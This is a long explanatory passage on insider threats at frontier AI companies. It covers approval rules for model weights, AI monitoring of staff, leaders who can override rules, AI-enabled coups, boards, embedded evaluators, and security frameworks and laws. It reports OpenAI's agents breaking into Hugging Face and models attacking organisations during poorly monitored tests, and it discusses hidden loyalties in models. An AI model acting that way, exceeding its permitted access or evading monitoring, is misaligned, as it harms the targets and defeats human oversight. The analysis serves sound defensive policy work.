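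The logs that identify a thief can also identify an employee who collects evidence of wrongdoing, and the person looking for that employee may be the head of the organisation. In 2016 Jes Staley, chief executive of the British bank Barclays, asked its security staff to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a senior recruit. They failed, but regulators fined Staley about £642,000 in 2018.

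Even unsuccessful searches can keep people quiet. Suppose 20 employees know that a manager has hidden a dangerous test result, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 88%. If fear of surveillance lowers each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to 64%, and at 1% it falls to 18%.

Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier AI companies to give certain staff a way to report serious dangers anonymously within the company. Staff lose much of that anonymity if the monitoring team can see who opened the reporting page. To protect it, the company can have an outside body run the channel, keep its records from managers and investigators, and let staff use it from their own devices.

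Olken's experiment in Indonesia offers some evidence on who should run such a channel. In some villages he distributed anonymous comment forms for reporting problems with the road project. On average, the forms did not measurably reduce missing spending. They did reduce it where schools handed out all the forms without involving the village government, because local leaders could not then steer the forms to their supporters.

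A thief may also claim to be a whistleblower, and an outsider may persuade a sincere employee that stealing a model is a public service. A good reporting channel reduces these risks because an employee can use it without taking any files. She can say where the evidence is, and a reviewer who already has access can examine it there.

### Fair treatment and support

Surveillance and punishment are meant to make disloyalty risky. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have studied another approach, which is to give staff fewer reasons to be disloyal. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* describes this approach as a complement to rules, technical limits and monitoring. It focuses on perceived organisational support, which is roughly how far employees believe their employer values them and cares about their welfare. Fair pay decisions, help with personal difficulties and a manager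 who listens to complaints can all raise it.

Carnegie Mellon University's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017) presents a survey of organisations that share information about insider threats. Insiders misused computers less often in organisations where staff felt better supported, and the relationship was statistically significant. But only 23 of about 90 organisations took part. The survey also cannot show whether support reduces misuse or whether organisations with little misuse find it easier to be supportive.

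Moore warns in *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction* that relying too heavily on punishment and control can make insider threats worse. He used the survey and three real incidents to build a computer model of employees who become disgruntled, though he calls some of its assumptions arguable. Disgruntlement was the main motive for 27 of the 209 American spies in Herbig's study, or 13%. Support might also have helped some of those who spied for money, if they had debts that an employer could have helped them manage. It would probably have done little for Hanssen, who was drawn to spying before he joined the FBI and whose supervisors mostly gave him average or favourable reviews.

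Support has another advantage over surveillance, because frightened employees hide their mistakes. If someone has just typed her password into a fake website, the company needs her to say so within minutes. She is more likely to do that if the last colleague who admitted a mistake got help and kept his job.

Heavy monitoring can also make it harder to recruit. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* cites a 2017 study by Holt, Lang and Sutton in which job candidates who read that a company monitored its staff heavily thought it less ethical, and might be less likely to accept an offer. The usual justifications did not improve their opinion of its ethics. People can accept monitoring without approving of it, though, and Thiel and colleagues cite a survey in which explaining its scope and purpose raised employees' acceptance by about 70%. They also suggest letting staff help decide what is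 off limits.

### AI that examines staff activity

Reading every employee's messages and file records used to take too many people to be worthwhile. AI systems can now do much of that reading, and AI companies are well placed to use them. OpenAI has advertised for investigators of insider risk. In the October 2026 case at the company, prosecutors listed questions that the engineer had allegedly asked workplace AI tools, so somebody could recover a record of them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in February 2026 that it aimed to keep central records of its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. The announcement is not evidence that such a system works.

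There are good arguments for using AI to monitor staff. An AI system could have read all of Hanssen's searches on the day he made them. It can consider context that a simple alarm ignores, such as whether an engineer who copied files at midnight was repairing a fault. If it shows investigators only the few relevant records, fewer people read their colleagues' private messages than if humans did the searching.

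But better software does not remove the base-rate problem. Suppose an AI system wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent people, a tenth of the earlier rate, and still catches 99% of malicious ones. Among 2,000 staff with one malicious person, two-thirds of the people it flags will be innocent. If it examines everyone afresh on each of 230 working days, it will raise about 460 false alarms a year. A well-written explanation of why someone looks suspicious may also make an investigator more confident than the evidence justifies, much as the FBI became convinced of the CIA officer's guilt.

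Cheap monitoring also removes a reason to limit who is watched. A company that had to pay people to read messages would choose carefully whose to read, but one with an AI system can search everybody's at little extra cost. The same system could look for a thief, a whistleblower or staff who want to form a union, depending on its instructions. Whoever can change those instructions could also make it ignore a particular person. A company that relies on a single system therefore risks all its monitoring failing at once, and the private information the system collects is worth stealing.

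A company can keep most of the benefit by limiting what the system monitors. It could examine every session on the servers that hold the model weights, and every change to the approval rules that protect them. Investigators could search an employee's messages only with a stated reason and the consent of two people from different departments, one of them outside security. The system would record each search in a log that the investigators could not alter, and an independent reviewer would read the log every month.

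## Leaders and administrators who can override the rules

Every approval rule relies on a list of people who may approve, and someone has to maintain that list. If one administrator at the hypothetical company can edit it alone, she can get around the two-of-six rule that restrains the six storage engineers by adding a second account for herself, approving her own request and copying the model weights.

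The smallest sufficient group for a harm therefore has size

min(k, r),

where k is the fewest people who can cause the harm while the rule is in force, and r is the fewest who can suspend the rule and then cause it. Raising k above r achieves little. In the earlier example of five key holders, the risk under a three-key rule was 0.0078%. If one administrator can switch the rule off, and she has the same 2% chance of being compromised as each key holder, the risk rises to about 2%, more than 250 times as high. If switching the rule off takes two administrators, each at 2%, the total risk is only about 0.05%.

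Changing a rule should require approval from at least as many people as the action it guards. But somebody can also change the rule about changing rules, so final authority has to rest with an owner, a board or a court. At that level, a company can use delay and publicity instead of more signatures. For example, the system could notify every key holder of any change that loosens a rule, then wait a week before applying it.

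A chief executive without an administrator's password can still override the rules by ordering an administrator to make the change and dismissing her if she refuses. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left office. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox the same evening. If each official independently had an 80% chance of refusing such an order, three in a row would all refuse about half the time, and ten in a row only 11% of the time. But the refusals turned the order into a public scandal. Within two weeks Nixon had to accept a new special prosecutor, and he resigned the following August.

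The count should therefore include the power to appoint key holders. A chief executive who chooses all five can appoint three allies without breaking a rule. To prevent this, a company can have different people choose different holders and require the board's consent to remove a key holder.

### One person at the top of the nuclear chain

The American system for launching nuclear weapons has strict rules for junior staff but none for the president. In an underground missile launch centre, two officers must act together to launch, and normally a second crew elsewhere must do the same. Only the president can order them to launch. He can consult advisers, but the law doesn't require anyone else to agree. To prove his identity, he reads a code from a card to officers at the Pentagon, who then send the order to the crews. The code doesn't show whether the order is wise or lawful.

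There are serious reasons for letting the US president alone order a nuclear launch. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that, so after detection and a briefing the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. If a launch needed two people, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing one of them. The rule also began partly as a restraint on the armed forces. After the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, President Harry Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his express authority, and a 1948 policy reserved the decision for the president.

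In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from the course and later discharged him. James Schlesinger, defence secretary in Nixon's last weeks in office, said afterwards that he had told commanders to check any unusual order with him, though he had no legal power to block one. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that officers could refuse an illegal order, but that he didn't know exactly what would happen next.

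Most proposals for change treat starting a nuclear war differently from responding to an attack. A bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, which Congress has not passed, would forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. In 2018 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed requiring the defence secretary to certify that an order for first use is genuine and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, suggested requiring the consent of the vice-president and the speaker of the House of Representatives.

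A president can dismiss the defence secretary and the attorney general, as Nixon's case shows, but not the vice-president or the speaker. Those two are therefore a stronger check, though a speaker from the rival party might also refuse for political reasons. An unreachable official could also block a rightful order. If two officials each have an independent 10% chance of being unreachable, this would happen 19% of the time if both must consent and 1% of the time if either one's consent is enough. An attack on Washington could make both unreachable at once, which is why the proposals don't cover retaliation.

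A false warning could also mislead a second person, as the altered web page misled all of Bybit's approvers. In November 1979, American air defence computers displayed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario was running on them by mistake. Officers found the error within minutes by checking the radars and satellites directly.

The argument that leaders must be able to override the rules to act quickly hardly applies to an AI company. Its most urgent decisions are usually to stop something, such as a faulty model, and the rules suggested earlier let one person do that. Releasing a model or copying its weights can wait until several people have reviewed the request.

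### Exclusive access to powerful AI

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the more extreme danger that a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI companies are the most likely to do this.

Leaders who want to remove the limits on their power normally have to win supporters, which restricts what they can openly do, as Davidson explains in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Davidson and his co-authors suppose that AI surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, planning and persuasion. Someone with exclusive access to such a system would have a great advantage over opponents. If the system could also replace staff who might refuse to help, that person would need supporters less.

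Access will probably narrow in two ways. Rising costs may leave fewer companies able to compete, and managers within each company will probably restrict dangerous capabilities to fewer staff. A chief executive could still demand unrestricted and unmonitored access, perhaps by saying it would make him more productive or reduce legal liability. Least privilege can therefore concentrate power if it applies only to junior staff. A small group might also conceal how capable its internal system was, so nobody outside would know that a check was needed.

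Forethought recommends several safeguards for AI companies:

- Companies should write rules for their models' behaviour that forbid them to assist with a coup, help anyone get round security, or build hidden loyalties into later models.
- Auditors should search models, training data and code for such loyalties.
- Security should be strong enough to stop senior executives, as well as outsiders, from using a model without its safeguards.
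- Companies should tell others what their models can do and how they are using their computing power.
- Several independent organisations should have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no small group has them alone.

At the hypothetical company, the third safeguard would mean that the chief executive's account can't open the model's weights, that the system logs his use of internal models like anyone else's, and that he can't turn off the logging. This would barely hinder his work, since running a company seldom requires copying its model.

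Davidson and his co-authors concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. But they argue that the leader couldn't remove government oversight alone, and that safeguards are harder to abolish when they work efficiently and have convincing reasons behind them. They also think some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. The argument about government oversight is the strongest because it doesn't depend on the leader's motives.

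Sharing capabilities creates the risk that any organisation with access could misuse or leak them. A company can reduce that risk by keeping a model's weights on its own servers and letting others use the model there, but the company could then cut off their access. The argument also assumes AI far more advanced than what existed in April 2025, as its authors acknowledge.

The hardest objection is that supervisors could be captured or abuse their own power. An AI company could hire, flatter or mislead the officials who oversee it, and a government could use its authority over the company to seize the system for itself. Heads of state are among the people the safeguards are supposed to restrain. Davidson and his co-authors want technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature, which would at least mean that an outsider had to capture two institutions. Letting supervisors inspect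 or pause a system is also safer than letting them direct it, because a captured supervisor with only those powers could cause delay but could not use the AI for his own ends.

Davidson uses the political scientist Naunihal Singh's study of military coups to explain how a minority can win. Officers want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to convince each of them that the others have already joined. One tactic is to gather the senior commanders and announce that everyone has agreed, counting on nobody to object. A chief executive could do the same in a meeting about a risky release. Recording votes privately beforehand, as suggested earlier for approvers, would show the doubters that they were not alone.

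### When someone manipulates the leader

A leader may cause a disaster because someone else is using him, but an outsider may only need to impersonate him. If staff will carry out any order from the chief executive, a thief can exploit that with a convincing imitation. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the finance chief and the other colleagues were all computer-generated fakes.

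The right remedy depends partly on how the leader would respond to a check.

| Why the leader gives a harmful order | How he is likely to treat a check | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has deceived him | Accepts it once he sees the evidence | A separate source of information, a return phone call, a short delay |
| Someone is threatening him | May be privately relieved | A confidential way to report the threat, and a rule that he can't act alone |
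| Someone is bribing him | Evades it quietly | Financial disclosure, and records he can't edit |
| Someone has sincerely persuaded him | Argues against it and may replace those who disagree | Advisers with other sources, and approvers he can't dismiss |
| He wants power for himself | Tries to remove it | Approvers he can't dismiss, enforcement by the system, and outside scrutiny |

Advice can keep a deceived leader from making a mistake, but it will not stop an ambitious one. Requiring a second person's consent can help in every row of the table, provided that the leader can't override the requirement and the second person doesn't rely on the same false information. But the second person may also be wrong, and will sometimes block an honest leader's good decision.

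Such a rule can also protect the leader. Many shops and banks fit safes that nobody can open until a timer runs out, and put up notices warning robbers of this. Criminals likewise have less reason to threaten a chief executive's family if everyone knows that he can't hand over the weights. A company can ask its leaders to accept these limits before any dispute arises, when none of them knows who will be the target.

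### Boards that can dismiss the chief executive

Someone has to be able to restrain a leader who won't accept oversight. Frontier AI companies have tried several arrangements for this, which give the overseers very different powers.

| Check | What it can block | Who can remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's non-profit board in November 2023 | Any decision, by dismissing the chief executive | Formally the board itself; in practice, staff and investors |
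| The safety committee of OpenAI's non-profit since October 2025 | The release of a model | The non-profit's board, within promises made to two states |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nothing directly; it elects directors | A large enough majority of shareholders |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing; they report what they find | The company, by ending or narrowing their access |
| The White House accord | Nothing | Any company that stops complying |

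On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They needed nobody else's consent. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Many employees owned shares they hoped to sell in a planned deal. Altman returned after five days, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

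Helen Toner, one of the three directors who left, later said that Altman had withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the events concluded in March 2024 that his conduct did not require his removal, and he rejoined the board. The board's legal power to dismiss him was not enough. The directors had given staff little explanation and had no successor whom the company would accept. Outsiders can't tell whether the staff's revolt corrected a mistake by the board or defeated the only body able to restrain the chief executive.

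OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, but its non-profit still appoints the directors of the business, and its safety committee can halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, says the non-profit kept total control only in the narrow area of safety, and sees early signs that it is not exercising enough oversight. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The state's attorney general alleges that 80 incidents showed a loss of control, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive can't dismiss an attorney general, but a lawsuit usually comes after the harm has happened.

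The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The company designed their share of the board to grow to a majority. The trustees can't veto a release, but the directors they choose can dismiss the chief executive. They elected Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. These appointments don't show whether the trustees would act against management in a crisis, as OpenAI's board did. If five trustees decided by majority, an outsider who won over three of them could gradually replace the directors, so trustees need protection too. Anthropic's rules also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

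### Evaluators inside the company

A board can act only on what it knows, and outside evaluators may tell it and the public what managers leave out. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check the company's safety practices and report incidents. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asked companies to leave evaluators full editorial control. It also said evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings.

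On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies already had a large commercial partnership. Each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic conceded in the announcement that there were no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to pay for their work.

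In negotiations over publication, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, which is a reasonable fear because evaluators are insiders too.

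Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 15 October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators start with less access and need approval to publish.

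METR could freely publish the main conclusions of its earlier *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was separate from this arrangement, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have helped rivals speed up their own development. METR did disagree with Anthropic publicly in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

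OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November, with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual assessors and chooses which staff they may speak to. One safety researcher told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to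 deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that their access falls short of what Altman had promised. Under the terms he quotes, Apollo can't publish something it learned only from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. A reader can therefore learn that something is missing, which is much better than not knowing, but not what it is.

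Staff may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A company could reduce that fear by agreeing in advance which conversations with evaluators it will never punish.

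Evaluators may also be too close to the companies they evaluate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that the social ties METR discloses would disqualify a financial auditor. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, but a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors often deferred to the banks they oversaw and were reluctant to speak up. Carmen Segarra, an examiner the Reserve Bank had stationed at Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012. She said this was because she had refused to soften a critical finding. The Reserve Bank denied it, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit before trial.

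Rotating evaluators would weaken personal ties, but it would help more if someone other than the company chose and paid them, and if ending their access early required the consent of a body such as Anthropic's trust. The chief executive could then not quietly end their access, although the company could still withhold information.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, a committee of the board and an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though a company that broke it would risk embarrassment.

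Both companies have since cited the accord when announcing evaluators, which suggests it has had some influence, but both had promised to embed evaluators before it existed. Its terms are also easier to meet than those promises. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its November scheme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge of employee-like access.

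## What AI companies have adopted and how well the borrowed rules fit

The White House accord calls for internal controls but doesn't help a company decide how many people should be able to open a model's weights. RAND (2024) offers a much more specific benchmark. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and described five levels of security for model weights.

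### Five levels of security for model weights

As with its later levels for research ideas, RAND matches each level to the strongest attacker that it should probably stop.

| Level | Strongest attacker | Insiders | Who may reach the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Amateurs, then professionals looking for easy targets | Outside the threat model | At level 2, relevant employees, including the whole development team |
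| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Background checks for all, and screening every six months for people with access | 100 people through a system that limits output, 50 on an isolated network, 20 able to make copies |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Occasional tests of employees' integrity | As at level 3, but no one or two people can physically reach the machines without further approval |
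| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Protection for executives and others who handle sensitive material | As at level 4, with supervision for everyone who enters |

RAND leaves insiders out of level 2 even though it considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. A company can therefore reach level 2 even if one engineer acting alone could still steal the weights.

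According to RAND, recruiting an insider is easier than many people assume because recruiters can hide who they are and what they want. If an engineer thinks AI is advancing too fast, a recruiter can pose as someone with a plan to slow it down. If she thinks her employer is too secretive, the recruiter can offer to make its work public. She may refuse to help a foreign government but agree to help a cause she already believes in.

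At level 3, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and nobody may be able to bypass this rule. Each full copy of the weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. Level 4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that guards the weights take effect. This prevents a thief who controls two employees' computers from proposing and approving a change that takes effect overnight.

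The executive's consent matters more than the limit of 20 people. Suppose the 20 people and the head of information security, who is not one of them, each have the same independent chance of being compromised.

| Who must agree to a copy | Risk if each person's chance is 1% | Risk if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 20 | 18% | 88% |
| Any two of the 20 | 1.7% | 61% |
| One of the 20 and the head of information security | 0.18% | 8.8% |

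An outsider can choose the weakest pair among 20 people, but there is only one head of information security, which also makes her the obvious target. If her chance of being compromised rises to 30% while the others' stays at 10% each, the risk under the third rule is 26%.

Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the list of authorised people to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. They also disagreed about the upper levels. Some believed that level 3 would stop every attacker, and others believed that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are informed judgements, and RAND recommends them only as a rough tool for comparison.

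Companies and regulators have used the levels in this way. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly in line with level 2 for models that could help people make biological weapons, level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. By RAND's definition, level 2 does not cover insiders, though Google may do more than its framework recommends. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic cited that judgement in February 2026 when explaining why it had rewritten its safety policy.

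### Anthropic's two-person control

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company had not established that the model needed them, but could not rule it out. The security half of the protections is meant to keep model weights safe from most attackers.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. Under one of them, an employee who needs access to the model weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The company had also begun to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, close to the 5% that RAND suggests at level 3.

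Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to protect against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the model weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access or can request it for a limited time, and anyone working for a state. The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because an engineer with no special cunning would qualify if her job let her request access.

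By these definitions, the six storage engineers at the hypothetical company are sophisticated insiders and most of their 34 colleagues are basic ones. The standard would cover the people who would first have to break into the storage system, but not the six who could already copy the weights. The two-person control restrains people with access, but Anthropic does not promise that it and the company's other measures are enough.

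The exclusion was wider than the previous one, which according to Anthropic covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company changed the footnote on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, and called the revision minor. Critics objected that the company had lowered the standard just before applying it. Some also asked how the standard treated staff at the cloud companies whose computers hold the weights. Defenders replied that leaving a group out of scope does not mean ignoring a theft by one of its members.

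The narrower wording may well have been more honest, since a company should not claim to stop people it can't stop. But the change also removed a reason to improve, because under the old wording Anthropic would have had to strengthen its defences against ordinary employees with access or admit that it had missed its own standard.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version, which it calls a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as effective from 8 July, centres on recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and regular risk reports with provisions for external review. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

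Anthropic has acknowledged that the gap in its protection against insiders remained. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's risk report of February 2026, which left sophisticated insiders out of scope because stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

Outsiders have checked some of Anthropic's claims. The company holds several security certificates that required audits, and it reports that outside auditors suggested important improvements to its first ASL-3 design. These certificates show that a company has a process for managing security and follows it, but not whether a determined engineer could copy the weights. The public knows about the design audits only from Anthropic's summary.

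### What five companies have published

Other companies have disclosed less about how their controls would stop an insider. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that employees needed approval from several people to access the research storage that holds sensitive model weights. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards that can withstand malicious people inside and outside the company. OpenAI has also installed fingerprint scanners at its offices and restricted who may discuss secret projects, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Futurism.

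Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 allows only a small number of experts to access its most dangerous category of model, with as much protection against theft as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI said in August 2025 that its security was enough to stop a motivated thief who did not work for a state.

| Company | Position on insiders | Approval by several people | Number of people with access |
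|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Covers staff without access to the weights, excludes those with it | Required for access to the weights | Not published |
| OpenAI | Safeguards should withstand malicious insiders | Required for storage that holds sensitive weights | Not published |
| Google DeepMind | Follows from the RAND level it recommends for each model | Not specified beyond RAND's levels | Not published |
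| Meta | General protection against hacking and theft | Not specified | "Small number" for the most dangerous models |
| xAI | General protection against thieves outside governments | Not specified | Not published |

Every entry is a company's own statement, and the documents date from different years. A company may also have good controls that it keeps secret. But an outsider can't work out how few people it would take to steal the model weights at any of the five companies. The unauthorised change to Grok's instructions shows that a published rule can fail when one person can ignore it.

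Some of the most revealing security tests have come from outsiders the companies had not hired. The researchers who reached OpenAI's shared code in July 2026 are one example. In late October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems, according to NDTV. It claimed to have reached messaging channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the exposed data included business contacts and basic user records. Neither break-in is known to have reached model weights, so they show weaknesses in the companies' general security but do not test the controls on the weights.

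### Legal duties and outside audits

Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with its AI law. Delaney and colleagues report that signatories must protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by AI models themselves, and describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office. A draft from early 2025 made RAND's level 3 the minimum, but under the final text each company sets its own security goal, which must cover insiders. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these duties, and Meta refused to sign.

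California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The largest developers must publish a plan that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. They must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and send summaries of those risks to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act, which has nearly identical wording on these points, takes effect in January 2027.

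These state laws require a company to describe its precautions and follow them, but they set no minimum standard. A company could comply by publishing a weak plan and keeping to it. The laws do make false claims riskier, since California can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues proposed a common template for the reports. Its three parts on insider threats cover what an insider could do with the company's models, why someone might turn disloyal, and what opportunities the controls leave. Companies would report roughly how many employees and contractors have each kind of access, including access to the weights of retired models that are still dangerous. They would also report security violations, the number of people flagged as possible risks, and whether staff who are being pressured have a confidential way to report it.

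The template would also count people who can use a model without its usual safety filters. If the internal model will help design a weapon, an insider with that access can ask for the design without stealing the weights. Requiring two people to approve every copy of the weights would not prevent this, so a company needs separate limits on who may use an unfiltered model and for what.

The proposal would put details about insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, because a public list of weak points would help a thief. The reason is sensible, but the secrecy leaves the public unable to judge the defences. The annex helps only if the regulator has staff who can assess and protect it. Anyone who stole annexes from several companies would have a guide to attacking all of them.

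An outside audit could check whether such a report is true. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors use non-public information to verify companies' claims about safety and security. The paper describes four levels of assurance, from a limited audit of one system to continuous verification that could detect deliberate deception by the company. It recommends the first level for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

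Even a modest audit of protections against insider threats could produce useful facts. An auditor could count all the accounts that can read the weights, compare the total with the number in the company's report, and ask an authorised engineer to try to copy a dummy file alone. The company could publish the result without revealing how the controls work. The auditor would need as much independence from the company as an embedded evaluator does.

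### Warnings from OpenAI's staff

Employees may know about a weakness long before an auditor does. In September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reported that two employees had emailed senior executives months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no further protections.

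The newspaper had seen the messages, so the evidence for the warning is strong. It is harder to say whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack. But the employees could only try to persuade the executives responsible for the release date. If either employee had been able to pause a test for 24 hours, as in the rules suggested earlier, the company would have had to examine the concern before continuing.

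Independent researchers told The New York Times that OpenAI had also initially disregarded their reports of security flaws. Some exposed employees' internal messages, and others could have exposed the company's code and users' conversations. OpenAI replied that it takes reports seriously, has internal channels for safety concerns and acted immediately on the flaws the researchers found. It also accepted that it needed to improve its security faster.

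In a November investigation carried by NDTV, Reuters cited five people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said staff had been raising security concerns, including with the board, since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Three of the people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models, which employees often modified for their own work.

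OpenAI said it now reviews those tools regularly, invests heavily in security and is one of the most targeted organisations in the world. One source told Reuters that a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. That would be a substantial response, but it came after the Hugging Face attack and years after the first warnings.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked as a researcher at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 memo to colleagues that China could infiltrate the company and learn from its research. He called the memo "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". After an outsider broke into the company's messaging system, he shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He said sharing the memo was part of the reason, but the company said his security concerns did not lead to his departure. Whatever the real reason,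 colleagues who heard only his account may have concluded that warning the board was dangerous.

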